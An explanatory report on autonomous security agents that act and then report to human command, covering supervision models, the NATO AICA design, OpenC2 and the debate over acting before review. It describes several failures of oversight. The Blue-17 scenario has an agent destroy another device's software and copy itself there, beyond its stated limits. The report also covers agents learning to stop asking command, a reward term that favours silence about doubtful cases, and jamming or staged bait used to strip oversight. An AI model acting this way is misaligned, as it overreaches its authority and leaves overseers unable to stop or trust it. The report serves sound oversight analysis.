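# Autonomous security agents that report to human command: how they act, what they report and where oversight falls short

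## How security agents watch, act and report

An autonomous security agent is software that detects attacks on a computer system and can choose and carry out a response without a person directing each step. It might block an internet address, disconnect a computer from the network or lock an account. It then reports what it did to the people in charge, such as staff at a military headquarters or a company's security team. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) gives the usual reasons for building such software: skilled defenders are scarce, some attacks require a response within seconds, and sophisticated malware can cut or fake the link between a machine and the remote centre that monitors it. But the agent can be wrong, and it has already acted by the time anyone reads its report.

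### One incident, from sensor to review

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment on an office laptop and it starts ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A monitoring program on the laptop, called a sensor, records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, calls any such observable occurrence an event. Logins and software updates are also events, and nearly all events are harmless.

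An alert is a notice from a detection system that something may be an attack. For example, a detection rule might raise an alert when one program rewrites several hundred documents within a minute. That program could be part of an attack, but it could also be a backup tool or a converter someone is running on a folder of old files. Treating harmless activity as an attack is a false positive, and treating an attack as harmless is a false negative. A stricter threshold for raising alerts usually produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

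The agent now looks for context, such as where the program came from and whether it has turned up on other machines, then reaches a verdict. The NIST guide defines an incident as, among other things, an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or the system that holds it. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to apply defined criteria and consider known false positives before declaring an incident. A human analyst can use some judgement in doing this, while an agent typically uses a confidence score and a cut-off.

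The agent then contains the attack, which means stopping it from spreading. It disconnects the laptop from the network, except for the channel that security staff use to manage it. A person would probably do the same. The *Ransomware Response Checklist* from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, tells victims to isolate affected systems immediately and to power them down only if they cannot disconnect them. Switching a machine off wipes its working memory, where investigators may find traces of the attack. Isolation protects the shared file server and the other laptops, but the agent must also kill the program to stop the encryption on this laptop.

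The agent then sends a report, which should include the machine's name, the evidence for the verdict, the action taken and its time, and the laptop's present state. The analyst checks the verdict. If it was right, the analyst removes the malware, restores the lost files from a clean backup and reconnects the laptop. If it was wrong, the analyst needs a rollback, which undoes the agent's action and restores the earlier state. All of this work depends on the records. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to preserve the integrity and provenance of what responders write down and collect. One way to do this is to keep a tamper-evident log, which exposes any later change or deletion. An ordinary log on the laptop would be less reliable, because the attacker had access to the laptop and could have altered it.

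In August 2026, Microsoft published the timings of a real attack that a malicious file had started on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to select isolation as its response, began isolating the computer 14 seconds later and finished at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alert. No analyst acted in that time. Anyone who wanted to object to the isolation had 14 seconds to do so before it began. This is a vendor's account of one success, so it cannot show how often the software isolates the wrong machine.

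### The command unit

The command unit consists of the people and central systems that security agents report to and take orders from. In the armed forces, this is a command-and-control node within a hierarchy. The American example is the Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), which received that name and a higher status in May 2025 (Mavica, 2025). DCDC has authority to direct defensive work across 45 areas of the military network, each belonging to a combatant command, a service or an agency, and it checks whether those organizations have carried out its orders.

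In a company the command unit is usually the security operations centre, the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and handles incidents. Its authority is more negotiable than a military commander's. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit research organisation, recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out what the centre may do. An agent that works for the centre can hardly have more authority than the charter gives the centre. Some organisations have no such team. MITRE notes that in small businesses security work is one duty among others, so nobody may deal with an agent's Friday evening report until Monday.

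Traditionally, sensors send data to a central command unit, where analysts make all the judgements and start any corrective action remotely. Kott expects agents and remote centres to coexist, with a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth. The NATO research group that designed the agent Kott describes planned for the possibility that the link to command fails.

### What an agent can do, and what a mistake costs

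Five responses cover most of what security agents do. Their costs differ a good deal when the verdict is wrong.

| Response | Cost if the verdict is wrong | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Staff or customers lose a service; unrelated websites may share the address | Easily: remove the rule or let it expire |
| Isolate a machine | One employee cannot work; if the machine is a server, everyone who depends on it stops | Easily for a laptop; a server may need repair after interrupted jobs |
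| Lock an account | The owner loses mail and files; if programs use the account, they fail | Easily, once someone notices |
| Delete a file | The organisation loses a document, or a program breaks | Not at all without a copy |
| Restore a backup | Work done since the backup disappears, often with the evidence | With difficulty, unless someone first saved the machine's current state |

Small design choices move a response up or down this scale. Deleting a suspect file is the least reversible response in the table, but quarantine, which locks the file away instead, is one of the more reversible. Microsoft lets analysts undo quarantine from the same history page where they can release an isolated computer or restore a stopped service. Setting an expiry time is another such choice, and it limits the damage from an error that nobody spots. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment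 measure should last, with examples ranging from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent fix.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give software that builds, defends and tests other software. It treats reversibility as the most important because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". It would let an agent isolate a production computer within preset bounds if there is a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise, a person should approve the isolation first. The argument is sound but incomplete, because restoring a computer does not recover the time lost while it was isolated. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop in a moment, but the employee may already have missed a morning's work. If the isolated computer controls a hospital pump or a production line, the lost time may be the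 main harm.

Kott accepts that an agent may break the computer it defends, and weighs that risk against the losses that could follow if it does nothing. This comparison favours isolating the laptop even when the agent is only moderately confident, because isolation would take up an hour of one person's time, while waiting could expose the company's shared files. The comparison may not favour isolating a payment server on the busiest day of the year.

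### Three ways to supervise

Under approval before action, the agent proposes a response and waits until a person agrees. Under a veto window, the agent announces a response and carries it out unless a person stops it within a set time. Under review after action, the agent acts and a person examines the action later.

In the laptop example, if the agent must wait for approval, the analyst on duty can refuse, ask for more evidence or choose a milder response, such as locking the employee's account. Meanwhile the ransomware keeps running, and it may reach the file server before anyone answers. Approval also protects less if the analyst has stopped checking. After forty correct requests in a morning, the analyst tends to approve the forty-first. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough.

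With a veto window of, say, sixty seconds, the analyst can still prevent the isolation but has little time to investigate. If no one objects, the agent goes ahead. The window therefore gives people control only while someone is watching. In a company without a night shift, it delays overnight isolations by a minute, and staff can review them only afterwards.

By the time the analyst reviews the incident, the agent has already taken the laptop off the network. The analyst can still release it, keep it isolated or change the agent's settings for next time. If the agent had instead wiped the laptop and restored last week's backup, the analyst might have nothing left to decide about this incident.

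An agent that acts without asking first may still be carrying out a human decision. A pre-authorised action is a response that people have approved in advance for stated conditions, such as isolating any employee laptop on which an unknown program encrypts files, but never a server. The people who approve it have time to think but do not know the particular case. Organisations also mix these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on language models, lists approval before execution, review afterwards and escalation triggers as common patterns. With an escalation trigger, the agent works alone until it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible step or low confidence. The arrangement can differ by tool or task.

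Writers often speak instead of a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but these terms match the three arrangements only roughly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a person as on the loop when the machine acts within preset bounds and the person can veto or halt it in real time. That could mean stopping the isolation before it starts or halfway through, since only a veto window guarantees a delay before the machine acts.

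Researchers disagree about whether automation and human control trade off at all. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) defines human involvement as H = 1 − A, where A is the agent's autonomy, so any gain in autonomy is an equal loss of involvement. The idea descends from a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. In the version associated with *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), one step gives the person a limited time to veto. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects the single scale and argues that designers can aim for high automation and high human control together. The laptop example suggests he is at least partly right, because adding an expiry time and a release button gives the analyst more control without making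 the agent less autonomous. But neither helps the analyst prevent the action, and that kind of control does trade off against autonomy. Shneiderman makes an exception for rapid systems, such as airbags, in which people have no time to intervene, and asks for extensive testing and monitoring instead.

### From quarantine to language-model agents

Antivirus programs have long quarantined suspect files without asking anyone, and intrusion prevention systems automatically drop network traffic that matches known attacks. Later products, known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), automatically run playbooks, which are written or programmed sequences of response steps for a given kind of incident. In each case a person chose the response before the attack began. Vendors also planned for mistakes. An earlier Microsoft product, for example, offered a bulk undo command and a way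 to exempt a company's own programs from needless quarantine. Meanwhile, researchers trained agents through trial and error on simulated networks, where the agents could block addresses, isolate machines and restore them. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) observed that nobody yet used such agents in practice.

The agents that vendors have sold since 2025 are built on large language models. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that keep a memory of the case, plan, call other security tools and revise the plan as results come in. On the laptop, a playbook might isolate the machine, open a ticket and notify the analyst. A language-model agent might read the email that carried the attachment, search other mailboxes for it, find a second recipient and lock that person's account. Unlike a playbook,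 the agent chooses every step by open-ended reasoning, based on what the previous step turned up. Supervisors therefore can't read the sequence before the incident, as they could with a playbook. Many systems in use today are still hybrids. At QNET, AI models helped to reach the verdict, but a ready-made playbook carried out the isolation. Lazer and colleagues found that progress centred on automating workflows, not on giving agents unrestricted authority.

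### Five tests of oversight

An oversight gap is a point where nobody in the command unit can understand, stop, reverse or answer for what the agent does. An action can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The QNET isolation, for example, was easy to reverse and left a full timeline, but nobody had a practical chance to stop it. Five questions therefore need separate answers.

1. Can people understand the action? The analyst needs the evidence behind the verdict, in a form that a competent person can check in the time available.
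2. Can they stop it? *Builder, Defender, Breaker* asks for a halt that staff have tested in drills, and one that works from outside the agent's own software, because an attacker may have corrupted whatever runs inside.
3. Can they reverse it? This covers the technical state and also the consequences that no rollback repairs.
4. Can they reconstruct it? Shneiderman likens detailed audit trails to the flight data recorders of civil aviation, which let investigators study a failure after the fact.
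5. Can they say who answers for it? Someone set the agent's limits and accepted the remaining risk, and the organisation should be able to name that person before anything goes wrong.

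## A NATO design for agents that ask command and act if no answer comes

A military vehicle in combat may lose its radio link to headquarters, and its crew seldom includes a security specialist. A NATO research group called IST-152 designed a security agent for this situation. When the agent finds a suspicious program, it asks the command unit what to do, and if no answer comes, it decides for itself.

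Scientists from 11 countries worked on the NATO design between September 2016 and September 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the result. A reference architecture lists the parts a system needs and how they connect. This one is meant to let agents from different NATO members work together. The group knew of no existing agent with the abilities it described. Researchers tested a prototype in an exercise in 2022.

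### The agent's job and its five functions

Kott and colleagues consider a single platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone, whose computers are or may be infected with malware. They cite a US government audit that found vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission in nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017. The enemy may be jamming the radio, or the crew may have to stay off it to avoid detection, so the agent must find the malware and destroy or weaken it mostly without help. The agent has five functions.

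1. Sensing and world state identification: the agent collects data about the platform and about itself, compares them with patterns it has learned and flags anything that looks like a problem.
2. Planning and action selection: it draws up possible responses, ranks them by cost, speed and risk, and picks one.
3. Collaboration and negotiation: it exchanges information with other agents, the command unit or a human operator, for instance when it cannot reach a usable conclusion alone.
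4. Action execution: it carries out the plan with an administrator's privileges, checks whether each step worked and what else changed, and adjusts the plan if something went wrong.
5. Learning: it uses the results to improve the other four functions.

The last of these, learning, can change the agent after people have approved it. The design leaves open whether the agent learns nothing during a mission, learns only to gather material for reports, or revises its own goals and policies as it goes. The group's list of unsolved problems includes whether testers can verify what an agent has learned.

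One example shows how the functions work while the vehicle can still reach command. A maintenance computer infects a parked vehicle, and the malware starts probing the vehicle's internal network. An agent notices the probing and warns the agents on the other subsystems, and the vehicle sends a notice to command. The malware then alters a file in the system that handles orders and status reports, which leads to a second notice. At command, another agent spots the rising number of notices and sends queries back. The agents on the vehicle then isolate their subsystems without anyone's approval. They start repairs, and the maintenance team finds the malware.

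The design also provides for a remote controller that can observe, direct and modify what the agent does, and update its software. The controller may be "human or automated", so a question to command might not reach a person. Remote control also depends on a working link, and Kott and colleagues accept that it will often be impossible. Their open research questions include how and why to overrule an agent's goals, and how people and agents should work together. Their roadmap puts human interaction and trustworthiness in its third phase, after about five years of work on planning, execution and learning, so the agent could act well before anyone had worked out how to supervise it.

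### The exchange, step by step

The group's example of an exchange with command begins when an application behaves suspiciously in a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted software.

1. The agent recognises that it needs a decision from command.
2. It sends a question, such as whether to delete the application, stop it or do something else.
3. Command replies with an order, for example to uninstall the application. The reply must be authenticated, meaning that the agent can verify who sent it.
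4. The agent checks whether it can carry out the order, for instance whether it has the necessary permissions.
5. It answers "will do", or "cannot do" with an explanation.
6. If it can comply, it makes a plan and executes it.
7. It reports success, or failure with an explanation.

When the link works, this is a reasonable form of approval before action. Command hears from the agent three times, and any refusal includes a reason. However, the agent agrees to comply at step 5 but doesn't check whether other services depend on the application until step 6. If an important service does, command may learn of it from the final report, after the application is already gone. It would be better for the agent to check dependencies before agreeing and to include any problems in that reply.

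In the other, much shorter branch, command does not respond and the agent makes a local decision. The branch ends there, with no step for telling command afterwards what the agent decided, what it did or how it turned out. Kott and colleagues also give no waiting time and no rule for an answer that arrives late. They do not separate mild responses from severe ones, so an agent that gets no answer could inspect the application more closely or delete it.

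Elsewhere, the design requires the agent to supply data on request so that the controller can judge whether to trust it. Kott's 2023 overview repeats this requirement, but only when conditions permit. Reporting on request works poorly when the agent has acted without an answer, because if jamming blocked its original question, command does not know that anything happened and has no reason to ask. The obvious fix is for the agent to store a report of every local decision and send it, unprompted, as soon as the link returns.

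### Blue-17: twenty-eight seconds without command

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) works through a longer case, which the NATO group reprinted as an appendix. Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23 are friendly agents, each on its own device, such as an Android phone. Red-35 is enemy malware that has reached Blue-17's device. The times below are measured from Blue-17's startup.

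| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets in, and Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks command for instructions |
| 3 | No answer; Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | Still no answer; Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives, and Blue-17 judges it invalid |
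| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 puts a copy of itself in Blue-23's place |

De Lucia and colleagues say that the times only illustrate the flow of events and do not represent the speed of any real system, so it would be unfair to criticize the design for giving command just 2.78 seconds before the agent turns elsewhere, or under 12 seconds before it acts. It is fairer to criticize the order of events, because they chose it.

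At 12 seconds, Blue-17 still lacks the confirmation it wanted before doing anything destructive. Because it is not confident in its own verdict, it takes the fairly restrained step of diverting Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy system where defenders can watch an attacker. This is a sensible default for an agent that cannot reach anyone, but acting alone despite such doubts fits poorly with the paper's guidance a page later. The paper requires a fully autonomous agent to be highly confident in both its detection and its response. For low or moderate confidence, it suggests a semi-autonomous version that contacts command and waits.

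The action at 28 seconds is harder to defend. Blue-23's reply has an invalid signature, and Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has taken over Blue-23. But an invalid signature shows only that something is wrong with the message. Interference could have damaged it on the way, or the enemy could have sent a fake in Blue-23's name. In the second case, a bad forgery would be enough to get a healthy agent destroyed by its own side. An enemy who did control Blue-23 might also have its keys and be able to sign correctly.

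Blue-17 had five seconds between the bad reply and the attack on Blue-23. The timeline shows no second attempt to reach command in that time, although the attack was more drastic than the action Blue-17 had first asked about. The timeline also ends without a report.

### Silence as permission

The NATO exchange resembles a veto window, but without the assumption that people have received the announcement. Blue-17 cannot tell whether command is still considering the question, has sent an answer that got lost, or never received it, so it treats all three cases alike.

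Because the agent acts if no answer comes, an enemy can easily remove oversight by jamming the link to command, and can choose when to do it. Authentication makes it hard to forge an order from command, but it cannot ensure that a real order arrives. Jamming alone does not make the agent do anything harmful, but it might if combined with bait. The enemy could stage activity that looks like an infection on an important computer, block the agent's question to command and let the agent disable the computer itself.

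Kott and colleagues accepted this because communication links often break in combat, experts are scarce, and waiting for a lost message lets the malware keep running. They add that in a military setting, the harm of breaking a friendly computer has to be weighed against losses that include death and destruction. This form of the general argument for acting before review is persuasive when malware is about to disable a moving vehicle. It is much weaker for the group's own example of an exchange, where the application is already in a sandbox and waiting a few more minutes would probably do little harm.

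A rule for when command does not answer could take account of this difference by having the agent isolate a suspicious program for as long as the link is down, and delete it only if isolation fails. Kott mentions a fail-safe mode, and even self-destruction, for exceptional cases where they are needed for safety. The earlier NATO document leaves the question of when and how the agent should fail safely to future research.

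In another appendix to that document, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar suggest physically separating a lethal system's weapons from anything the agent controls, so that even a rogue agent could not reach them. This limit would hold even under jamming. Thomas and Drašar are also less sure than their colleagues that autonomy is always worthwhile. They consider it debatable whether an agent is worth the added training and certification if a system needs stable links to decide quickly but has unreliable ones, or if it must decide correctly under all conditions.

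Learning could make the problem worse. De Lucia and colleagues worry that Blue-17 might learn that requests to command "are generally fruitless" and stop making them. They propose rewarding the agent for defeating malware. Under jamming, a request takes time and brings no help, so an agent that maximised this reward would have reason to stop asking. They call for constraints that respect the chain of command but do not specify any.

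One remedy is to reward communication directly. The NATO document includes a sketch of a simple agent, AGENTX, that manages decoy servers and can send a "cry for help" to people or other agents. Its reward is

R = a × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + b × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + c × (justified cries ÷ false cries)

where a, b and c are weights that the designers choose. Resources freed becomes negative when an action uses resources up. The last term is meant to encourage useful calls and discourage crying wolf, but it can encourage silence too. Suppose AGENTX sends ten justified cries and five false ones. The ratio is 2. If it calls only when it is nearly certain, and sends six justified cries and one false one, the ratio rises to 6, even though four real attacks now go unreported. It would thus learn to keep quiet about doubtful cases, where a person's judgement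 is likely to be most useful. (With no false cries at all, the formula divides by zero.) The sketch was only a proof of concept, and a penalty for each unreported attack would correct much of this.

### Hiding from the enemy while reporting to command

Kott and colleagues require the agent to stay hidden because malware that finds it will try to destroy it. Any message could reveal the agent, so Blue-17 encrypts its question, splits it into small pieces, hides them in ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes to an address that keeps changing. That may work for a short question, but a full report, with logs and a sample of the malware, would be larger and harder to hide.

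De Lucia and colleagues make two further proposals that make sense against an enemy but make mistakes harder to investigate. First, the agents pass on only the alerts that matter to the soldiers' current mission. This spares soldiers too many messages, but an investigator may need the alerts that the agents filtered out. Second, the agents split stored information into fragments and spread them over many devices, so that an enemy who captures one device learns little. An investigator can then reconstruct the information only if enough of those devices return. By overwriting Blue-23, Blue-17 may erase some of the fragments and the best evidence of whether Blue-23 was compromised.

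Under the NATO design, agents would upload their data to a central store once they return to a safer area with better links. The stated purpose is to collect lessons and improve other agents. The upload could also support after-action review if it included the verdict, the evidence, the failed attempts to reach command and the effects of each step.

A complete report can still be wrong if the agent that wrote it has been compromised. Kott and colleagues propose a hardware chip that measures the agent's software when the device starts, so that others can check it for tampering. They acknowledge that this does not catch an attack on the agent while it is running. An uncompromised agent can also report something false if the enemy has fed it misleading observations. Kott and colleagues suggest that command compare reports from several agents, which would help only if several agents can reach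 it.

### Whose computer the agent may damage

Early in the NATO document, Kott and colleagues say that destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, must follow rules of engagement and are allowed "only on the computer where the agent resides". Blue-17 breaks that rule at 28 seconds, when it quarantines or destroys software on Blue-23's device.

The design's rule on copying does not permit this. It lets an agent copy itself to a second friendly computer under exceptional and well-specified conditions, but it does not let the agent destroy what is already there, and nobody in the scenario specifies those conditions. The scenario comes from a separate paper, which may explain the mismatch, although Kott co-wrote both that paper and the chapter that sets the limit. The mismatch still matters because a programmer who follows the document's scenario will produce an agent that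 breaks that limit.

The paper addresses part of the danger. It cites the Morris worm and Stuxnet, which spread beyond their intended targets, and proposes that a certain number of devices agree before an agent copies itself to a new one. It also suggests that an agent remove or destroy itself if it finds that it has left its network. The first safeguard would probably have stopped Blue-17, which had received no valid reply from anyone. It would also have left Blue-23 in place if the enemy did control it, and a designer should decide in advance whether to accept that risk.

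### OpenC2 and what a status code leaves out

The NATO exchange describes what the agent and command should tell each other but not the format of the messages. OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a standard language for sending commands to security equipment and receiving replies. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved its first specifications in July 2019. Kott and colleagues mention OpenC2 as a way for the agent to pass orders to the tools that carry them out.

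A command needs an action and a target. The May 2024 draft of version 2.0 from OASIS lists 20 actions, among them deny, contain, delete and restore. One of its examples is a command for a firewall to block a connection.

| Message | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Action | deny | Prevent something |
| Command | Target | TCP, from 1.2.3.4 port 10996 to 198.2.3.4 port 80 | The connection to block |
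| Command | Start time | 1534775460000 | 20 August 2018, 14:31 UTC |
| Command | Duration | 500 | Half a second |
| Command | Response requested | ack | Confirm receipt |
| Reply | Status | 102 | Accepted but not yet complete |

The reply is a single number, which means that the firewall has accepted the order. Because the sender asked only for confirmation of receipt, it may never receive a message about whether the block worked. A sender can instead ask for a reply on completion, which is the default. Code 200 then means success, 403 means that the device understood the command but refuses to authorise it, and 500 means an internal error.

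None of these codes gives a reason for the action, a degree of confidence or a side effect. A firewall that cut off an attacker and one that cut off a field hospital would both return 200. OpenC2 has optional space for free text and additional results, so a designer could add such details, but a reply without them still meets the standard. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) deliberately leaves detection, analysis and the choice of response to other systems, and the later draft assumes that someone has already decided to act and that the act is warranted. That is reasonable for a firewall under orders, but with an agent like Blue-17, command mainly needs to find out whether the act was warranted.

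Silence also has a meaning in OpenC2. If a sender asks for no response, the device should reply only if it meets an error, so silence indicates success. If the link is jammed, the error message does not arrive and the sender may mistake a failure for a success.

The standard nevertheless has some useful features that the NATO exchange lacks. Code 102 means "received, still working", which lets the sender distinguish a delay from no answer. If command could send an agent a similar signal, the agent would know that somebody had its question and could wait longer. A sender can also use an empty query as a heartbeat to check whether the other side is responding. Identifiers link each reply to its command, and an optional field names the authenticated sender or the authority behind a message, which would help an investigator determine who ordered what.

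The 2024 draft also has a one-way notification, which an agent could send without being asked to report a decision it made while command was silent. But the draft defines no common fields for this notification and leaves its contents to the profiles for each type of equipment. Agents from two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard and still send command quite different accounts of the same kind of action.

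## The argument over acting before a person has reviewed

The NATO agent acts alone because it may be unable to reach anyone. A company's agent can usually reach someone, so the company must decide whether the agent should wait for an answer. Supporters of acting first say that attackers now move faster than people can decide, and that there are too few experts for the number of alerts. Opponents expect the agent to make mistakes that an analyst would have caught, and to repeat them many times before anyone notices.

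### How long defenders have

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when the average was 1 hour and 58 minutes. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike, which sells automated defence, published these figures with a warning that security teams must be faster than attackers.

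CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because some attackers have started to use AI agents. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports the company's estimate that such an agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens. During a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, one agent switched to another method 29 seconds after it was blocked. Seventeen minutes later, it had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Amazon's security chief described a July 2026 case in which an AI agent completed a whole attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

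Microsoft, which also sells defences, reports the same trend. It believes AI has cut the time needed for the steps after a break-in, such as finding passwords and moving between machines, from "days to minutes" (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). But Rapid7, another security company, finds that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks, and that attackers have been slower to adopt AI agents than the technology would allow.

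Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports an even shorter figure. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time before this hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders usually have longer than 22 seconds to act. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the figure measures the time until the second group gets access, not the time until it does damage. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

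An analyst who takes 15 minutes to decide could still act within the average breakout time of 29 minutes if the alert arrives early enough. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, in September 2026, detection alone took 19 minutes. The first response took 19 hours and containment another nine hours, partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person. An agent with permission to act could have saved most of a day.

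Neither an analyst nor the software at QNET, which needed about two minutes, could respond within the record time of 27 seconds. That record is therefore weaker evidence for acting before a person has reviewed than it seems. Limiting in advance what one stolen password can reach would help more against an attack that fast.

### Too few experts and too many alerts

Kott expects the shortage of experts to get worse as the number of machines that need defending grows, since self-driving cars, for example, will not each carry a security specialist. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 US government report that counted 700,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs and a 2021 British survey in which half of businesses lacked basic security skills. These figures are several years old and cover everyone from auditors to engineers, so they do not measure how many companies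 lack someone to answer an agent's question at night.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a service that analyses 7 trillion events a day and picks out more than 14 million leads. Spending one minute on each lead would take about 29,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. CrowdStrike is clearly right to call manual review at this scale "unfeasible".

But the same service sends its customers only about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly a hundred a day in total, which a small team could read. The volume of data is therefore a good reason to let machines sort alerts, but a much weaker reason to let them act on the few that remain. It becomes a stronger reason to let them act if the sorting works badly and leaves analysts with thousands of doubtful alerts.

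### Why a person might make things worse

Besides citing shortages and broken links, Kott argues for autonomy because he doubts that a person should step in even when one is available. He compares the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The passenger could grab the wheel, but has probably driven little since buying the car and is less alert than the software. Kott thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in computer security, because engineers designed driving for humans, while events on a network are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. He would have people choose the agent's goals, training data and tests beforehand and correct its goals and limits afterwards, but not intervene during a response.

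The argument is persuasive about sudden interventions, such as a passenger grabbing the wheel, but less so about an agent asking an analyst for approval before it acts. An analyst who has five minutes to consider whether to shut down a payroll server has time to think, unlike a startled passenger.

Some practitioners want to remove approvals altogether. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and has since started an autonomous-defence company called Armadin, told the *Wall Street Journal* that with a human in the loop, defence is "going to be too slow". In *Speed Is a Trap*, Berrey (2025) quotes him and agrees that people cannot sort a thousand alerts in a millisecond, but calls full autonomy a route to "corporate catastrophe". Mandia has deep experience of real break-ins, but both men may have a commercial interest in their positions, since Mandia has a company to fund and Berrey wrote his reply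 for a company blog.

### Many attacks are slow

Lohn and colleagues accept that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step, but they add that humans are "not entirely outmatched", because copying large files takes time and even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. Mandiant's data support this. The median time intruders spent in a network before being discovered rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and it was 122 days in espionage cases, where waiting another 15 minutes for approval would usually make little difference.

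There is usually time for a person to review an alert before the agent acts, but not always. An intruder can explore quietly for two weeks and then encrypt everything in an hour, and the alert may come only when the encryption starts. How long to wait therefore depends on what the alert shows. If a spy has been reading email for months, the defenders may even prefer to keep watching until they have found all the spy's entry points, because an agent that locks the first suspicious account would reveal that they have noticed.

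### One mistake, many times over

If a detection rule mistakes a routine software update for malware, it will be wrong on every computer that receives the update. An analyst who had to approve each isolation might approve two or three, then question why every computer in the accounts department seemed to be infected. An agent that did not need approval could isolate 600 computers in the time the analyst took to read the first request.

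The agent may also make a real problem worse by trying to fix it. Boris Tane, a software developer who has founded a company on the idea, wants AI agents to deal with system failures first and page a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Responding to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases, but worries about an agent that tries several repairs and fails without recognising that it cannot solve the problem. People then join late and have to work out both the original fault and what the agent has since done to the system. They may even have to work against the agent while it keeps trying. Hochstein is writing about outages and making a prediction rather than describing an actual incident, but a security agent that keeps isolating machines after each failed repair would create the same difficulty.

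People who favour acting first can answer that a cap would contain much of this. An agent that must stop and ask after its tenth isolation in an hour cannot isolate 600 computers. But fast-spreading malware would also trigger the cap, stopping the agent when it is most useful.

Analysts also know things that the agent does not. SecurityBrief Asia argues that security work is mainly a matter of decisions, which depend on business priorities and other context, so faster execution solves only part of the problem. For example, an analyst may know that odd traffic at midnight comes from a test attack the company ordered, or that the finance server has to stay up until payroll has run. The company can give the agent some of this knowledge as a list of exceptions, but the list will contain only what somebody thought to write down. A night-shift analyst at an outside contractor may also lack this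 knowledge.

### Getting the defender to do the damage

An attacker may find that the easiest way to shut down a company's services is to trigger the company's own defences. Some versions of this attack are old and simple. Traffic with a forged sender address can make an automatic firewall block the real owner of that address, who may be an important supplier. If a system locks accounts after a few failed logins, an attacker can lock out every employee whose username they know by entering wrong passwords.

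An agent that can do more than block an address gives an attacker more to exploit. Lohn and colleagues warn that skilful attackers can manipulate the inputs of AI systems to produce wrong decisions "of the attackers' choosing". They also point out that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems could achieve it by turning them all off. Together, these problems mean that the staged infection that could fool a NATO agent would also work against a company, without any jamming.

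Approval offers some protection, because an analyst might hesitate to switch off the company's main database because of one alert. But attackers can fool analysts as well, and a hurried analyst who sees only the agent's summary will probably accept the agent's conclusion. Approval helps most when the analyst has another source of evidence, such as a phone call to the person who runs the server.

### Blame without control

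An agent might wrongly shut down an online shop at three in the morning and report it a minute later to the only analyst on duty. Managers would want to know why the analyst let it happen, although the analyst had no chance to prevent it.

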